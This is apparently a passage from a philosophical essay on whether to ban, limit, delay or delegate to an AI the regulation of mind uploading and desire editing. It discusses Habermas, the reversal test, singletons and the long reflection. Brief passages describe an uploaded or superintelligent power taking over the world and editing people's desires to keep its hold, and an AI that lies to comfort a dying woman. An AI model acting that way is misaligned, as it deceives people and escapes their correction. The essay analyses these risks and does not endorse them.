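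That makes acceptance more specific, since it identifies something people shouldn't give up. Even Agar allows for the woman's decision. He says it makes sense to risk death by jumping from an out-of-control car heading for a cliff, and that someone facing death could reasonably accept the risks of radical enhancement for the same reason. He would still prefer to survive as a moderately enhanced version of himself if he could. The woman could therefore accept the scan because she is dying, but refuse to let the clinic remove her fear of death.

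## Restricting or delaying the technology

The woman in the clinic has a strong reason to accept some losses, because she will die without the scan. Her healthy neighbours have less to gain from it. The 400 townspeople who want to forbid people from deleting their copies might well ask why anyone should be able to make copies at all. It is clear how their values apply as long as each person has one body and can't edit their own desires, so they could try to keep the world that way.

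People could ban the technology permanently, limit its worst uses, delay it, or leave the decision to an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably acts on their values.

| Restriction | What it would prevent | Who would enforce it | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting ban on uploading or on editing desires | Cases in which present values give no verdict | Every government, or a single one with power over the rest | One country or company ignores it, or people die whom uploading would have saved |
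| Narrow limits, such as no copying without consent and no irreversible edits | Mass-produced workers and voters, and mistakes that nobody can correct | Courts, and inspectors who can look inside computers | Employers find the few people who will consent to anything |
| A delay while people reflect | Hasty decisions that nobody can undo | The same bodies as for a ban | It never ends, or it ends with no more agreement than before |
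| A decision by an aligned AI | Human errors in working out what our values require | The AI | It needs the very verdicts that people couldn't reach |

### What limits would protect

The best-known philosophical arguments for limits concern genetic engineering, so they need some adjustment before they apply to uploads.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that human rights depend on human nature, by which he means the traits typical of our species that come from genes rather than upbringing. He thinks that when we set aside differences in strength, looks and intelligence, something remains that entitles everyone to the same basic respect. This "Factor X" can't be reduced to reason, feeling or moral choice alone, because it depends on how such traits work together, so changing one of them might damage the whole. He wants governments to regulate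 biotechnology and to treat curing illness differently from enhancement. In a 2004 article he added that people's good traits are tied to their bad ones, so that someone who never felt jealousy would never feel love either.

This argument counts more against editing than against uploading. An accurate emulation has no genes, but it keeps the traits that genes produced, including jealousy. But if the clinic removed the woman's fear of death, it might also remove some of her fear for her husband. Fukuyama can't say which traits make up Factor X, so a regulator who relied on his argument would have to forbid every edit or guess which ones would damage it.

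The philosopher Jürgen Habermas is more specific. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, part of his book *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he takes up Ronald Dworkin's idea that morality relies on a line between chance and choice, or between what nature made us and what we do with it. Genetic engineering moves that line. Rorty (2004), in *Habermas on the Human Future*, sets out the argument in steps, which come to roughly this:

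1. People see themselves as the authors of their own lives, and see others as their equals by birth.
2. Parents shape a child's character, but the child can argue with its upbringing and reject it when it grows up.
3. A child can't argue with a genetic programme that its parents chose before it was born.
4. The parents have therefore made a decision about someone who can neither revise it nor do the same to them.
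5. If this became normal, people could no longer regard each other as free and equal, and liberal morality would lose its foundation.

Habermas would allow parents to prevent a terrible disease, because we can presume the child would have agreed. He would forbid genetic enhancement, although he describes his concern for the self-understanding of the species as a reason for caution, not a conclusive moral argument. Rorty points out that Habermas doesn't discuss how hard it is to separate therapy from enhancement. Critics have attacked Habermas's book for twenty years, but *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* (2024) concludes that its argument about autonomy still "holds promise".

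The argument doesn't apply to the woman if she edits herself, because she both makes the change and lives with it. It applies very well to an employer who copies her and removes the copy's wish to resign before switching it on, because the copy then starts life with someone else's intentions built in.

Unlike Habermas's designed children, uploads could also undo edits to themselves. The third step of the argument therefore fails for any upload who has the means to do this and might still want to. So his reasoning supports narrow limits better than it supports a ban. These limits would rule out editing another mind's desires without its consent and making any edit that removes the ability or the inclination to reverse it.

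Rorty suggests a more optimistic reply, that a moral community need not be restricted to one species. People have already extended rights to slaves, women and foreigners, and they might extend them to altered humans too. That would protect the copy's legal rights, but it wouldn't restore her wish to resign.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much of the opposition to enhancement is status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. Among other studies, they cite a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Respondents chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose the service they already had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose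 their existing service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to someone who thinks it would be bad to increase a certain quantity, such as human intelligence. If they think reducing it would also be bad, they are claiming that the present level is better than any level near it. Few levels are like that, so they need to explain why this one is. There may be a good explanation. For example, evolution has probably settled on the right size of heart for a human body, and making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing a lot of doors for no benefit.

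A second version deals with the costs and risks of change. Suppose a poison in the water supply slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and doctors cancel the effect with a permanent enhancement. Years later the poison begins to disappear, which will leave people smarter than they were before the poison. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. Bostrom and Ord argue that, if so, the enhancement would probably have been good even without the poison.

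We can apply this test to the fear of death. Someone who thinks it would be bad to reduce the fear presumably doesn't want to increase it. Suppose a chemical makes everyone more afraid, the clinic edits the fear back to its usual level, and the chemical then disappears, leaving people less afraid than they were at first. If nobody would want the lost fear back, the case against the edit looks weak. The test also poses a problem for people who object to much longer lives. Bostrom and Ord discuss a report in which the US President's Council on Bioethics worried about extending life but didn't wish for shorter lives, and they ask why the present maximum lifespan should be the right one.

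The test is less helpful with copying, because it needs a quantity that can go up or down by small amounts, and having a second copy has no clear opposite. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test also gives less definite results when a change is very large, as uploading is. Clarke (2016) argues that the test applies to fewer cases than they think, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof.

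The test is also difficult to apply to desires, because people have to use some values to judge whether a change would have good consequences. Someone who gives helping others a weight of 1 will tend to find 0.95 too selfish and 1.05 too self-sacrificing, because she judges both by her current weight. Her present level therefore seems best to her even without status quo bias. This explains her preference but hardly justifies it, since a committed racist could say the same about his racism.

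Bostrom and Ord don't claim to answer Habermas fully. They suggest that anyone who thinks parents shouldn't have more control over their children's traits should consider whether parents ought to have less. Habermas could reply that he objects to control the child can't contest, not to the amount of control.

### Why partial bans are unstable

Even if most of the world agrees to ban uploading, the ban may not last. Every government might prefer a world without uploads to a world full of them, but most of all want to be the only one that has them. If each of 200 countries independently has a 0.1% chance of lifting its ban in any given year, the chance that all of them keep it for ten years is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%.

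A single violation of a ban on mind uploading could undo most of what the ban achieved, because one uploaded worker can be copied a million times. Many other treaties survive a few violations. If one country breaks a ban on a polluting chemical, for example, the air gets slightly worse. Enforcing a ban on uploading would be easiest before the first human upload exists, while the work still depends on rare equipment and on brain data that nobody yet has. After that, inspectors would have to search for copies of a computer file.

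Competition weakens narrow limits in a different way. A rule against copying people without their consent would be well worth having, because it would stop a company from copying the woman against her will. But the company needs only one excellent worker, anywhere in the world, who will agree to be copied a million times and to work without days off. The rule would therefore do little to prevent the kind of selection that *Technology will destroy human nature* describes.

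A rule against irreversible edits is also difficult to apply. A clinic could store a copy of each person from before the edit and wake it after a year to ask whether it approves. But someone would then have to pause or delete the copy, and on some views of survival, this means each check would create a person and then kill them.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that if competition favours minds without the activities that make life worth living, the only remedy may be a global policy that changes which minds succeed. That requires what he calls a singleton, a single top-level decision-making agency that nobody can defy. The policy could use taxes as well as prohibitions. If uploads with no interest in friends or music made 10% more copies than others, a tax that reduced their copies by one in eleven would remove their advantage.

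A singleton need not be a world government. *What is a Singleton?* also mentions a friendly superintelligent machine, an upload that takes over the world, and a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favor each other. Under such a code, uploads might refuse to trade with any firm that edits its workers. This would be the gentlest way to enforce a limit, but it works only if the code's followers have something the firm needs.

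The obvious danger is lock-in, because an authority strong enough to stop every unauthorised upload is probably strong enough to stop anyone from replacing it. If it misunderstood people's values, or its rulers preferred their own, nobody could put that right. It could also stay popular by favouring its supporters when deciding who may make copies, and by editing other people's desires so that they support it. A safer design would give it only the power to enforce a short list of limits, and make that power expire unless people whose desires it had not edited voted to renew it.

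### Waiting and thinking

A delay would let people put off deciding what the permanent rules should be. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then take as long as it needed to work out which future would be best before doing anything irreversible. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has also defended the idea, suggests aiming for a world that keeps its options open and lets different groups try different ways of life. He recognises a paradox in this, because people may have to make some institutions permanent, such as those that protect free debate, to prevent one set of values from taking over permanently.

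Robin Hanson, who is willing to let later generations have different values, criticised the long reflection in 2021. He argued that stopping everyone from making irreversible changes would take a very powerful world government, and he doubted that it would be safe or would readily allow change to resume. The objection is serious because the delay would then carry the same risk of lock-in as Bostrom's singleton. It is weaker against a short delay that covers only copying and editing than against one that covers most of what a civilisation might do.

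People also need evidence to reflect on. Philosophers have discussed teletransporters for decades without agreeing, and living alongside uploads might teach people more than another century of thought experiments. If so, a delay that allowed no uploads would deprive them of the most useful evidence. The town could instead permit a few volunteers to upload, run them at normal speed and forbid copying and editing. Residents would then learn what it is like to be married to an upload, but they would still not know how competing with a million uploads would affect them.

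Values also change during a delay. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers several ways this century's choices could become permanent. One is self-modification, which people could use to make sure they never abandon their beliefs. A delay on uploading that left this kind of editing legal would let the most dogmatic people fix their own values before the period of reflection ended. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Qiu and colleagues, describes how beliefs could become entrenched without uploading or self-modification. Language models learn people's opinions and repeat them back, people become surer of those opinions, and the next models learn from the result. The paper reports signs that what people wrote to ChatGPT became less diverse after new versions came out. This is suggestive, but other things that change when a new version appears could also explain the drop.

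Participants in online discussions of value drift disagree about how much to fix in advance. One would lock in everybody's terminal values as soon as an aligned superintelligence exists, which could make permanent any mistake about what those values are. Another thinks freezing present values would be foolish, and wonders about fixing just a few abstract features of human life that our descendants would always endorse, though he admits he doesn't know which ones. He would worry less if groups with different values were spreading among the stars, because something he cares about might then survive somewhere, but he expects people to change themselves much faster than they can travel.

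### Leaving it to an AI

The critic who suggested building a friendly AI first thought that the question of uploads could then wait. Whatever the AI decided would, by definition, be in accordance with our values. The trouble with this becomes clear if we follow what the AI has to do:

1. It must forbid uploads if, and only if, our values require it.
2. To find out whether they do, it needs to know whether an upload preserves what matters in survival, and whether deleting a copy kills someone.
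3. It can get these verdicts only by extrapolating our values.
4. People were considering restrictions because the extrapolation might not give any verdicts.

An AI can decide by extrapolating human values only if the extrapolation works, in which case nobody needs a separate response to failure. Calling the AI "aligned" doesn't provide an answer when the extrapolation fails.

The circularity is only partial, because an extrapolation can fail on some questions and succeed on others. The AI might find that nearly every version of nearly everyone objects to copying people in order to torture them. It could forbid that at once and leave the other questions open. In the meantime, uploading must be either permitted or forbidden, and the AI's builders have to choose which. If they forbid it, the woman will die before the AI finishes the extrapolation.

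The participant who would lock in terminal values also described a more modest plan. The AI would cure many diseases, set up a system to stop people from building another superintelligence, and switch itself off. People would then have more time to decide about uploads themselves. This avoids the circle because preventing rival AIs doesn't require a theory of personal identity, but it leaves people's original disagreement unresolved.

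### Constraints that no wish can override

In *Position* (June 2026), Kazeev and Phan propose setting some of an AI's behaviour in advance, regardless of what extrapolating human values might produce. They would train AI systems to solve people's actual problems competently, within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. By lawfulness they mean supporting predictable rules that apply to everyone, not assuming that every statute is just.

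An AI with a constraint against lying can act differently from one with a strong preference against it. Suppose an AI could comfort the woman by telling her that the copy deleted yesterday was never conscious, although it believes the copy was. Say the comfort is worth 10 and the penalty for lying is 6. An AI that adds these up will lie, because the total is 4. With a penalty of 12 it would tell the truth, but it would lie again whenever the comfort was worth more than 12. An AI with a constraint first rules out every action that involves lying, then chooses the best of the rest. If nothing useful is left, it declines to help.

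Kazeev and Phan object that CEV is "volitional all the way down". If idealised people approved of kind lies, a CEV agent would tell them, whereas an agent built under their proposal would not, regardless of who approved. They justify the constraints by arguing that almost any set of goals needs accuracy, honesty and predictable rules to succeed. They add that each constraint can be checked against something outside people's opinions. For example, we can compare a factual claim with reality, and a statement with what the AI computes to be likely. They accept that choosing such standards belongs to a particular tradition, but say that AI developers have in practice already chosen them.

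These constraints would make an AI a much better adviser. It would tell the woman that philosophers disagree about whether she would survive, even if a confident answer would please her more. But the constraints wouldn't determine whether the technician may delete the second copy. If someone added the constraint "never kill a person", the AI would have to decide whether the copy is a person, and no measurement settles that. By Kazeev and Phan's own criterion, people may legitimately differ on a question that has no external benchmark.

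A constraint that nobody could ever revise would itself be a small lock-in. To avoid this, Kazeev and Phan propose that developers publish each version and let researchers, regulators and the people affected challenge it. People could then change the constraints, but the AI couldn't change them based on its model of what people would want. This division is sensible because an extrapolation may have gone wrong without anyone noticing, whereas people who change a rule in public can at least see what they are doing and change it back.

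### Whether a ban preserves values

A ban wouldn't resolve the conflict between the woman's three claims about survival, and a CEV calculation would still reveal it. But the conflict may not matter if the case never arises, just as a bridge that would collapse under a thousand tonnes is good enough if nothing heavier than a bus ever crosses it. People might want to go on living in a world where it makes sense to love one husband, hold one vote and fear one death, and a ban would let them do so.

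If people can repeal a ban on mind uploading and self-modification, it only postpones the test that these technologies pose for human values. A ban with a 1% chance of ending each year has about an even chance of ending within 69 years. To make it much more durable, people would have to make it so hard to repeal that later generations couldn't lift it even if they had excellent reasons, which would lock in the earlier generation's decision. Even a permanent ban wouldn't preserve every present value, because values also change without these technologies, as they did when many people stopped honouring their ancestors.

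Postponing the test can still be worthwhile if people use the time and the delay doesn't do too much harm. It does great harm to people who are dying if uploading would have saved them. The town could reduce that harm by letting the clinic's technicians preserve brains chemically, which is the first step of their procedure, while forbidding them to slice and scan the brains for now. If the woman chose preservation when she was very near death, she would lose little even if uploading turned out to be death, and she would keep her chance if it didn't. She would still depend on strangers to look after her brain until the argument was settled, and then to be willing to bring her back.
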